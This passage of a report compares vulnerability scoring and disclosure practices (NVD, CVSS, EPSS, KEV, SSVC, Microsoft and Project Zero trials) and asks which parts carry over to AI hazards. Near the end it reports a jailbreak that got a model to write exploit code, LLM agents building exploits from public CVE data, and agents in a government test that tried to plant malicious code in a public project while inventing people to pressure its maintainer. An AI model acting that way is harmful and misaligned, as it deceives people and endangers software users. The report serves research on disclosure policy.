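The NVD struggles instead with volume. It fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up, although its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

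The priority criteria that NIST adopted that month cover three kinds of flaw, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to use
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, such as operating systems and login systems

Everything else still appears in the database, but with the lowest priority and no date for analysis. NIST moved its whole backlog from before March 2026 into the unscheduled group. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw, and NIST will analyze it as resources allow.

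NIST used to calculate its own score for every flaw, but it no longer routinely does so when the numbering authority has already supplied one. This change is less conspicuous but may matter more for the reliability of scores. The numbering authority is often the product's maker, so many flaws will now have only the maker's rating. This saves duplicate work, but without NIST's score as a check, outsiders will find it harder to notice when a company underrates flaws in its own products.

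The change came just before the number of reported vulnerabilities rose sharply. In September 2026 the count for the year was a little over 67,000, and O'Flaherty cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the security firm VulnCheck counted its 100,000th vulnerability of the year in mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 at about the same time, roughly twice the previous year's 48,150.

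VulnCheck attributes most of these discoveries to researchers working with AI, but no single laboratory dominates. Anthropic runs a large programme for finding flaws with its Claude models, and VulnCheck credits it with 442 of the discoveries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest come from many researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools.

At five minutes each, scoring 100,000 flaws would take about 8,300 hours, or four to five people working full time for a year. Scoring is evidently only a small part of the NVD analysts' work, and users disagree on five-minute ratings. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

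### What a shared scale needs

Any field that wants comparable severity ratings, including AI, will need a written rubric with examples that settle hard cases. CVSS has one, but most people don't open it. Since 77% of surveyed users work in an online calculator, Wunder and colleagues suggest putting fuller guidance there. A rubric should also drop any question that informed people answer as if at random, even if the idea behind it seems important. FIRST did not drop the scope question from CVSS until 2023.

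A background in the subject clearly helps, but there is too little evidence to show whether CVSS courses do. The best predictor of accuracy in the survey was how well people answered seven questions about special cases in FIRST's documents. A short test of that kind before someone may publish ratings would be easy to run, and probably more informative than asking about years of experience.

A scale also needs an arbiter with no stake in the result, who independently rates at least a sample of cases and publishes both scores when they differ. The NVD did this for every flaw until there were too many. It could only use public material, but an arbiter for AI hazards would need access to the evidence that a developer keeps from everyone else.

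The arbiter's budget has to grow with the number of cases, and it should not all come from one contract. NIST's analysts had their most productive year in 2025 and still fell further behind. AI tools can increase the number of reported hazards much faster than a government agency can hire analysts.

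## Do high scores pick out the flaws that attackers use?

High scores are only a weak guide to which flaws attackers use. About half of all published flaws score High or Critical, but attackers use at most a few per cent, so most high-scoring flaws have no known attacks. The score predicts attacks better than chance, especially near the top of the scale, but other information predicts them far better.

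### A test borrowed from cancer research

In the 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients with similar people who did not have the disease. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) applied the same method to software, with flaws that attackers had used in place of the patients and a high CVSS score in place of smoking.

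An earlier version of the work, Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, describes the four sets of data:

- 49,599 flaws in the NVD, with version 2 scores
- 8,122 flaws with a public proof of concept in an archive called Exploit-DB
- 114 flaws that criminals could attack with exploit kits, which are ready-made attack packages for sale on the black market
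- 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks

The researchers treated a score of 6 or more as a positive test result. This threshold flagged 78.7% of the flaws in Symantec's records, but also 55.6% of the flaws missing from them. Flagging flaws at random would make these percentages equal, so the score did somewhat better than chance. By the raw counts, 3.6% of the flaws scoring 6 or more appeared in Symantec's records, compared with 1.3% of the rest.

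The researchers then drew samples of flaws that resembled the attacked ones. In this comparison, patching based on the score alone reduced the expected risk by only about 3%, which they considered negligible. Also considering whether a flaw had a proof of concept or a black-market exploit could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. However, some of the traits they matched on are components of the score, so the matching may have hidden some of the score's predictive power.

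Inclusion in an exploit kit was a much better clue that a flaw had been attacked than a public proof of concept was. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the flaws in exploit kits, 4% of those with only a public proof of concept, and 2% of those with neither. Symantec's products could not detect every attack, and the records leave out attacks by individual hackers on particular companies.

Public exploit code has probably become a worse clue to which flaws attackers will use since then. VulnCheck (2026) found exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, yet attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. AI tools wrote some of the exploit code, and much of the AI-written code does not work. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after news of a high-profile flaw.

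### How many flaws do attackers use?

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the same months, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The falling percentage does not mean that attacks are becoming rarer. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, shows the two counts side by side without dividing one by the other, partly because the CVE Program now lets more organisations issue CVE numbers, which increases the count of flaws but not the count of attacks. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that among newly disclosed flaws with scores of 7 or more, the number with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

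The share is higher if failed attempts count. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) used sensors that record any attempt to exploit a flaw, even against a machine that does not have it. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, the sensors picked up attempts on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws.

### What happens if you patch everything at 7.0 or above?

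Many organisations have a rule of this kind. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation Model Benchmarks* gives three rates for it:

- Effort: the rule selects 50.5% of all flaws.
- Efficiency: attackers try to exploit 5.1% of the flaws it selects.
- Coverage: it selects 76.8% of the flaws that attackers try to exploit.

Out of 1,000 typical flaws, the rule means patching 505. Attackers try to exploit about 26 of those (5.1%), so the other 479 patches fix flaws that they don't. Those 26 are 76.8% of all the flaws attackers try, so the total is about 34 and the rule misses about 8. The table compares the rule with a stricter one and with picking the same number of flaws at random.

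| Rule | Flaws patched | Attacked flaws patched | Patched in vain | Attacked flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7.0 or above | 505 | 26 | 479 | 8 |
| Random choice | 505 | 17 | 488 | 17 |
| Score of 9.0 or above | 144 | 14 | 130 | 20 |
| Random choice | 144 | 5 | 139 | 29 |

The 7.0 rule catches about one and a half times as many attacked flaws as random selection would, and the 9.0 rule catches nearly three times as many. "In vain" is slightly overstated, because the company's benchmarks cover only attacks in the 30 days after scoring, and a patch may stop a later attack.

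Empirical Security sells a competing prediction model, so it has an interest in making CVSS look bad. But its figures fit the older ones. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put the efficiency of the 7.0 rule at about 5–7%, and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* put it at about 6% in 2025. Both estimates come from people who build prediction models, but Allodi and Massacci, using different data, had found a hit rate of 3.6% for a slightly looser rule.

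Few companies could follow the 7.0 rule anyway. Jacobs and colleagues cite research across hundreds of companies, where the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Such a company has to leave most of its High and Critical flaws for later, and the rule doesn't specify which. The 9.0 rule fits that company's capacity but misses 20 of the 34 attacked flaws.

Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, looked at 1,733 flaws with confirmed attacks and found that 188 scored below 7. These were current scores, and raters often raise a score after attacks begin, so a company using a cutoff of 7 on the day each flaw was published would probably have missed more. The exact numbers deserve some caution because Heaton works for a small consultancy that has already corrected its figures once.

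### Estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the company generates the scores and FIRST, which also works on CVSS, publishes them daily.

The first version of EPSS was a formula with 16 variables that fitted in a spreadsheet. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that it could match the coverage of the 7.0 rule with 61% less patching. Later versions use machine learning to build a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. Version 3 used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, public exploit code and mentions on social media. The variables also include the answers behind the CVSS score,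 so the vector string can help to predict attacks even where the score predicts them poorly.

Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 of EPSS on a year of data ending in October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December, and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. Selecting every flaw with a severity score of 7.0 or higher covered 82% of the flaws that attackers tried, but it meant selecting 58.1% of all published flaws. EPSS reached the same coverage by selecting 7.3%.

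EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. Outsiders cannot easily check such results because FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

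EPSS's sensors mostly monitor machines that face the internet, so they are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. Many of the sensors detect only attacks that someone has already written a rule for. EPSS also does not account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences an organisation has.

Score-only notices would make the model's predictions worse, because much of its input is public detail about the flaw. A notice with only an identifier and a severity rating would leave many of its variables empty. The earlier spreadsheet version could score an undisclosed flaw, but FIRST gave up that ability when it moved to a central model that uses public data.

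### Lists of flaws already under attack

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA added Log4Shell to it on the date of the flaw's CVE record. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), an entry needs a CVE identifier, an available remedy and some relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure. The catalogue had 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all CVE numbers.

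A KEV entry is strong evidence that attackers use a flaw, but they also try many flaws that have no entry. In the December 2022 test, attackers tried 53.2% of the catalogue's flaws within the month, but these were only 5.9% of all the flaws they tried. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies that VulnCheck set up of OpenEMR, free software that by one estimate holds the medical records of more than 200 million patients. In 23 days the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue. All eight were in VulnCheck's own competing list.

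Mell and Spring, both of whom also worked on the test of the CVSS formula, proposed a way to estimate what such lists miss. Their measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), is the probability that someone has observed attacks on a flaw at any time since its publication. It combines the flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of a window, and the last score is scaled down if its window is shorter than 30 days. The product is the chance that every window passed without an attack, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in, never had a probability above 16% in any one window, but its probability over all twenty windows was 70%.

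The formula treats the windows as independent, and Mell and Spring acknowledge that small errors could add up if the windows are not. LEV can't replace CISA's catalogue. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% would include fewer than 60% of the catalogue's entries, because attackers use many flaws that each looked unlikely to be exploited.

### Ending with an action

CERT/CC took a different approach with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which dates from 2019. CERT/CC describes it as its own attempt to improve on CVSS. SSVC is a decision tree, and in the version for organisations that run the software, it asks questions such as:

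- Are attacks under way, or is there at least a public proof of concept?
- Can outsiders reach the system?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How badly would it affect people's safety or the organisation's work?

The answers lead to one of four instructions: defer the patch, apply it at the next scheduled maintenance, apply it sooner, or apply it immediately. SSVC doesn't use arithmetic, so nobody has to decide how many points a safety hazard is worth. CISA's entries on attacks, automation and technical impact in the Log4Shell record are answers to SSVC questions.

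SSVC is designed to let two organisations correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw, which makes it unsuitable as a public label. It also requires someone to find out whether attacks are happening. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* shows how to use EPSS probabilities as an input to SSVC.

### Where the evidence comes from

An analyst can work out a CVSS base score from a description of the flaw, without knowing anything about attackers, but all the alternatives need observations of attacks. FIRST's EPSS SIG, which develops EPSS, regards records of actual exploitation as its most critical data. Version 3 had 6.4 million of these records, each marking a day on which someone tried to exploit a particular flaw. The records came from organisations that together run hundreds of thousands of sensors. The KEV catalogue needs fewer reports, but they must be more reliable. LEV uses years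 of daily EPSS scores instead of its own sensors, so it inherits the errors in those scores.

There is very little public data on which flaws attackers have used and when. Mell and Spring could not say how accurate LEV is because no public record was large enough to test it, so they had to ask companies for data.

### Was CVSS ever meant to predict attacks?

Defenders of CVSS reply that all these tests judge it on something it was never meant to do. Even Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing the two systems, concedes that the CVSS documentation does not describe the scores as a measure of risk. The tests also count every attacked flaw equally, whether the result is a harmless probe or a hospital losing its records. They therefore cannot show whether high scores go to the flaws that do the most damage, which is closer to what CVSS is meant to rate.

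This is a fair defence of FIRST, but it does not help the organisations that had to patch by the score. In 2019 a CISA directive, BOD 19-02, gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, based on their CVSS scores. Under payment-card rules, merchants have long failed their external scans if any flaw scores 4.0 or more. According to Allodi (2020), such thresholds are arbitrary and far from the best way to manage risk, but they are easy to set as a standard for a whole industry.

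Much of the appeal of base scores is their convenience. They are public and seldom change, so an auditor can check whether a company met its deadline. EPSS scores change daily, so a company could fall out of compliance from one day to the next without having done anything.

CISA itself came to rely more on evidence of attacks. Its 2021 directive, BOD 22-01, required agencies to fix the flaws in the KEV catalogue, usually within two weeks, whatever their scores. A listed flaw rated 6.5 could now have a shorter deadline than an unlisted one rated 9.8.

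### What this means for other severity scales

Publishers of a severity scale for AI hazards should expect people to use it in the same way. If a level is the only number in a warning, regulators and customers will attach deadlines to it, even if the publisher tells them not to in the documentation. It would be safer to publish evidence of actual misuse in a separate field, which can change from week to week without changing the severity rating.

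The upper levels also have to be rare enough for people to act on. Half of all flaws score High or above in CVSS, and companies can fix about a sixth of their open flaws each month, so they can't treat every High rating as an emergency.

Testing whether a scale predicts harm requires a record of what happened after each rating. The software security field was slow to collect one. The attack data behind version 3 of EPSS begin in July 2016, nearly 17 years after the CVE list opened.

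## Does leaving out the details protect anyone?

Leaving out details protects people mainly while a flaw has no patch. Attackers who read only that a product is vulnerable still have to find the flaw. Once a patch is out, they can compare the patched and unpatched versions to find it, so leaving out details delays them far less.

### The dispute

Supporters of full disclosure want a discoverer to publish everything about a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. They argue that software makers put off repairs nobody is asking for, and that if attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy only hides it from the people at risk. They also point out that administrators with a working test can check their own systems and see whether a patch works.

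Supporters of coordinated disclosure answer that most attackers don't already know about the vulnerability, and that early publication reveals it to them before a patch is available. Even when a patch exists, large organisations need time to test and install it.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the technical details. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting makers choose the publication date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers working under the deadline fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws in time, counting a 14-day grace period. The team published the details of the other 60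 with no patch available.

It maintains that publishing those 60 did little harm. A report usually covers only one of the flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and turning it into a reliable attack takes a lot more work. Anyone able to do that work could have found a different flaw. This is plausible, but the team making the argument also set the policy, and it gives no attack counts. The team also assumes that the extra work is difficult, which was a safer assumption before AI models could do some of it.

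### Does publicity make anyone hurry?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested both sides' claims in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004). They found that software makers respond quickly to immediate disclosure, but attacks also become more frequent before declining over time. In a later paper, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment.

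The raw data look different. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software-engineering data, plotted the group's figures for flaws from 2001 to 2003. Publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the maker. Publicity may not have caused the delay, though. If people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix dangerous flaws first, private reporting will seem to speed up patching more than it does. The group tried to correct for such differences in its estimate, but no correction can cover everything that influenced a discoverer's choice.

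Project Zero's experience also suggests that pressure gets software makers to respond faster. One maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period. But a team with Google's name behind it can press harder than a researcher working alone.

The companies that have to install patches seem harder to hurry. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure* (2020) looked at 473 flaws that attackers had used, and reported that releasing an exploit before the patch did not create a sense of urgency among companies. When the exploit came first, attackers gained an average of 47 days. Kenna sold software for deciding what to patch, so it had a commercial interest. Flaws with early exploits may also differ from others in ways that help attackers, so the exploit code may not account for all of the 47 days. Still, the result counts against publishing an exploit early just to shock companies into action.

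### What do attackers do with a public flaw?

A zero-day attack uses a flaw before its public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such attacks in Symantec's records of files downloaded to 11 million real computers. They checked whether files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared in the records before those flaws were disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and in one case 30 months.

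Secrecy didn't protect the victims of these attacks, because the attackers already knew about the flaws. But before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Attacks on the other three infected thousands or even millions of users, and the Conficker worm alone reached about 370,000 machines before anyone detected it. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times, as other criminals reused exploits that already worked. That figure applies to flaws for which somebody had a working exploit before disclosure, and most newly published flaws won't lead to anywhere near that large an increase.

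Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that discoverers made public immediately with flaws they first reported privately to the maker or a security company. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, according to the pair's summary for LSE Business Review.

Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers moved on because full disclosure also led firms to put up defences faster.

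Telling the maker first therefore seems to have delayed attacks without reducing their number. The delay helps only firms that use it to install a patch. The damage could also differ even if the totals are equal, because the alerts include failed attempts. An attack in the first week, when hardly anyone has patched, is more likely to succeed than one three months later.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out together. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately attack when defenders are overloaded. If so, a year as busy as 2026 is a bad time to publish everything at once.

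Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to separate the effect of a patch from the effect of disclosure. When a software maker patched a flaw that was already public, attacks on it fell. When the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, which suggests that attackers learn about flaws from patches as well as from notices.

### Microsoft removes the descriptions

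In November 2020 Microsoft replaced the few paragraphs describing each flaw in its security advisories with a title, a CVSS score and the ratings behind the score. This was close to a real trial of score-only notices.

In *Vulnerability Descriptions in the New Version of the Security Update Guide* (2020), Microsoft used an old advisory to show that readers would lose little without written descriptions, though it conceded that the old paragraphs had been "comforting". The advisory covered a flaw that leaked information from the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Its first paragraph mostly repeated the title. The second explained that an attacker had to log on, which the attack vector rating already conveyed, and the third stated that the update fixed the problem. The ratings also showed whether damage could cross a security boundary, which the paragraphs did not.

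Childs (2020), in *The November 2020 Security Update Review*, partly agreed. He worked for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for flaws, and had written many nearly identical descriptions himself. He thought accurate ratings were all a reader needed for routine flaws, but he complained about how the unusual ones among the month's 112 flaws were handled.

| Flaw | What the advisory revealed | What Childs could not tell |
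|---|---|---|
| File sharing (CVE-2020-17051) | A score of 9.8, an easy attack, no action by a victim | Whether an attack could spread by itself from machine to machine. He advised people to assume so |
| Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines (CVE-2020-17040) | An easy attack, no login, no action by a victim | Which security feature the attack gets around, and how |
| Kerberos, a login system (CVE-2020-17049) | That an attacker could bypass a security feature | Which feature, how likely an attack was, and whether other defences would help |
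| Windows (CVE-2020-1599) | The title "Windows Spoofing Vulnerability" | Almost anything about it |

A modern Windows update fixes many flaws together, so administrators rarely get to choose which of its patches to install. They needed descriptions of the flaws to choose other defences in the days before installation, but they had only severity scores and had to assume the worst.

Childs guessed one of the missing details. Microsoft had not explained a flaw in its Exchange mail server, but Childs knew which researcher had reported it. That researcher had previously mentioned a way around an earlier fix, so Childs assumed this was the flaw. An attacker who followed the researcher's work could have made the same guess.

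Krebs on Security (2020) quoted Bob Huber of the security company Tenable, who thought the change helped attackers. He expected them to reverse engineer the patches, working backwards from the changed program to the flaw. He thought the IT staff who install updates had no time for that and often couldn't read CVSS ratings either. Tripwire, another security company, objected that the designers of CVSS meant it to produce a score, not to describe a flaw.

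Other organisations also repeated the gap in their warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *November 2020 Monthly Patch Release* (2020) listed the file-sharing flaw with its severity score of 9.8 and the words "Description unavailable".

Microsoft (2020) replied in December that people seldom read the old summaries and that many were outdated. It wanted to give customers useful information without helping adversaries build an exploit. Still, it restored a summary for the Kerberos flaw and expanded the questions and answers that accompany complicated cases. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would also use standard categories for the root cause of each flaw.

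Neither Microsoft nor these critics offered figures on whether attacks came later as a result, so the trial doesn't show how much leaving out the paragraphs improved safety. It does suggest that Microsoft could drop the prose for routine flaws with little loss, but for an unusual one like the Kerberos flaw, it had to put some back within weeks.

A maker also can't keep details private if the discoverer disagrees. Rapid7 (2026) describes a pseudonymous researcher, Nightmare Eclipse, who published details of six Microsoft flaws without coordinating with the company. In the same month, Microsoft was patching so many browser flaws that it stopped listing in its guide those in Chromium, the code its Edge browser is built on. Microsoft wasn't trying to keep these flaws secret, but an administrator reading the guide still loses the information.

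### Google announces a flaw before the fix

Microsoft withheld details about flaws it had already patched, but on 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial with unpatched flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It gives no technical details or severity rating, so readers learn even less than from a score-only notice. Big Sleep, Google's AI project for finding flaws, follows the same policy.

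The trial addresses a delay that users rarely see. Even if a chip company fixes its driver quickly, phone owners aren't safe until the phone's maker builds the fix into an update and they install it. Phone makers who see an early notice know that a fix is coming and have a reason to ask about it.

Willis argues that announcing a flaw this way will not help attackers, because Project Zero withholds anything it believes would materially help them find it. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) expresses mixed feelings about the policy, and concern that announcing a flaw without any indication of its severity could cause unnecessary panic.

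Willis is probably right about any single entry, but the whole list reveals more. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero had 44 open reports still within their deadline, and 30 of them concerned Apple's code for handling images. That could help someone decide where to look for flaws in Apple products. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, even though each notice is close to harmless on its own.

The figures below, taken from Project Zero's tables, compare flaws reported in 2025 with those reported in 2026. They leave out flaws reported after 3 August 2026, because only the ones that were fixed fastest have fixes so far. They also leave out one 2025 report that the team closed without a fix.

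| | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported January to 3 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 38 | 46 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 24 | 37 |
| Fixed in 91 to 104 days | 9 | 3 |
| Fixed later, or overdue at the last update | 5 | 6 |
| Median time to a fix | About 76 days | About 70 days |

Makers fixed about 87% of the flaws within 104 days in both periods, compared with 97% over the decade before the trial, so there is no sign yet that early notices speed up the first fix. But the numbers are small, and nine of the eleven late flaws were in Google's own products, such as its Pixel phones. A few slow teams at one company could account for the drop from 97%.

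The trial's main aim was to get fixes to users' devices sooner, but there is little data on this. Google Project Zero doesn't know when the first device was protected for 65 of the 94 flaws fixed so far. Most of the known dates are for products such as Windows, whose makers send updates straight to users, so there is no delay between the fix being ready and users being able to get it. There was a delay for a flaw in Samsung's image-handling code, which Project Zero lists as fixed on 7 October 2025. The first phone to get the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, received it three weeks later.

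The tables do not record whether anyone attacked a flaw between the announcement and the fix, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the notices are as harmless as Willis expects.

### Can attackers rebuild what a notice leaves out?

Exploits derived from patches have long been a concern. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues built software that compared the unpatched and patched versions of a program and produced an exploit for the flaw that the patch fixed. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, often within minutes, without needing a description of the flaws. The researchers didn't expect it to work on every patch, but they warned that an attacker who received an update early could use it to attack people who hadn't received it yet.

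Google Project Zero reports that attackers analyse patches and quickly work out the full details of a flaw, even when the maker and the discoverer try to withhold them. It regards a public change to a program's source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix. Defenders seldom have the resources for the same analysis, so a vague notice may leave them knowing less about the flaw than the attackers do.

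A 2024 experiment seemed to show that AI agents still depend heavily on a flaw's description to exploit it. Richard Fang and colleagues asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to exploit 15 known flaws. It succeeded on 13 when given the CVE descriptions, at an estimated cost of $8.80 per exploit, but on only one without them.

This experiment is weaker evidence for leaving descriptions out than it looks. Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and the experiment did not test what the agent could do with a patch instead of the description. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. The researchers who used AI to find so many new flaws in 2026 started without descriptions, since nobody had reported the flaws yet.

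By 2025 the cost of rebuilding an exploit from public material had fallen further. Saad Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a system in which language models collect public information about a flaw, set up the vulnerable software, and write and test an exploit. It succeeded on 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The system failed on nearly half of the flaws, and an attacker would still have to adapt a working exploit to real targets. But at a few dollars per flaw, an attacker can afford to try every new record and keep the exploits that work.

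Much AI-written exploit code still does not work, but Microsoft now warns customers that AI is speeding up both the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and advises them to install updates as soon as possible.

### How soon do attacks begin?

The time between disclosure and attack has shrunk, though the available figures measure slightly different things. Bilge and Dumitras found that, for flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later used, 42% of the exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time from a patch to the first known attack at 63 days in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. Of the flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks in 2025, about 29% were attacked by the day their CVE record appeared.

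These figures cover only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit. An administrator who sees a new CVE record can expect no attack, but any attack that does come will probably come soon. When an attack starts before the notice is published, leaving details out of the notice can't have prevented it.

The number of new flaws rose sharply in 2026, but attacks did not at first increase to match. Childs, quoted in CyberScoop about one of the year's large Microsoft updates, had "not seen a correlating spike in active exploits — yet". On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent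 nearly all of them.

If the centre is right, the greatest danger for most organisations is an old flaw they have not patched. Leaving details out of a notice does little to protect them from such a flaw, because attackers have had plenty of time to work out the details or find someone else's exploit.

### Which omissions still buy time?

*Before a fix exists*, it is still worth leaving out where the flaw is and how it works. This protects every user of the product, including those who never read security notices, until the fix arrives or somebody else finds the flaw. In Project Zero's trial, the fix typically took about ten weeks. Withholding details does not stop attackers who have found the flaw themselves. AI makes such independent discoveries more likely, so makers have less reason than before to treat 90 days as safe.

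A severity score at this stage is useful only to people who can act without a patch, for example by turning off a feature or disconnecting a server. A notice that advises users to turn off a feature has to name it, which also gives attackers a place to look. If users can't do anything yet, attackers are the main ones who can use a high score, because they learn that the flaw is worth looking for, so the notice should give only the product name and a date.

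Once a fix is out, leaving out the description delays attackers much less. For open-source software the delay may be no more than hours, since anyone can read the changed code. For other software a skilled attacker might need days, and a less skilled one has to wait until somebody publishes an exploit or a model produces one. Even a short delay helps people whose devices update automatically, but a typical company patches much more slowly and will still be exposed when the delay is over. It would be better off with a plain account of which features are affected and what to turn off, so that it could protect itself in the meantime.

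The case is stronger for holding back the working exploit for a few weeks after the patch, as Project Zero does for 30 days. Some attackers will build their own in that time, but others will wait for a free one. Administrators lose a convenient way to test their systems, though the software's maker can often supply a test that checks for the flaw without exploiting it.

Software that runs only on its maker's servers is an exception to much of this. The maker repairs it once for everybody, so customers have nothing to install and attackers never receive a patch to study. Details left out of a notice about such software can stay hidden much longer, provided nobody finds the flaw independently and no other maker's product has the same flaw.

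## Which parts of the software system have a counterpart in AI?

Most leading AI models run only on their makers' servers, so their makers can repair them centrally, as with online software. In other respects AI fits the software system less well. CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure are all designed for countable flaws in a particular version of a product whose maker can fix them. Some kinds of AI hazard meet these conditions better than others, as three cases from the summer of 2026 show.

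One counterpart in AI is a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Another is a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

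The last is an incident of harmful behaviour during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents working on a simulated hacking exercise in July began acting against real people on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

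| Part of the software system | Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Capability of Astra | Incident in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable flaw | Roughly, one technique | None, only test results | One, ten or 19, depending on how one counts |
| Affected version | The model with its June safeguards | A model still in development | Two models with some safeguards off and internet access on |
| Responsible maker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, but also AISI |
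| Fix | A new filter within three weeks | None, only limits on access and use | Changes to AISI's tests |
| Users who can apply it | None needed | None | Other organisations that test models |
| Known type of harm | Help with cyberattacks | Help with cyberattacks, or attacks by the model itself | Malicious code and deception |
| Record of past attacks | Scattered reports | None for this model | A few incidents that testers and developers found |

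### Flaws, versions and makers

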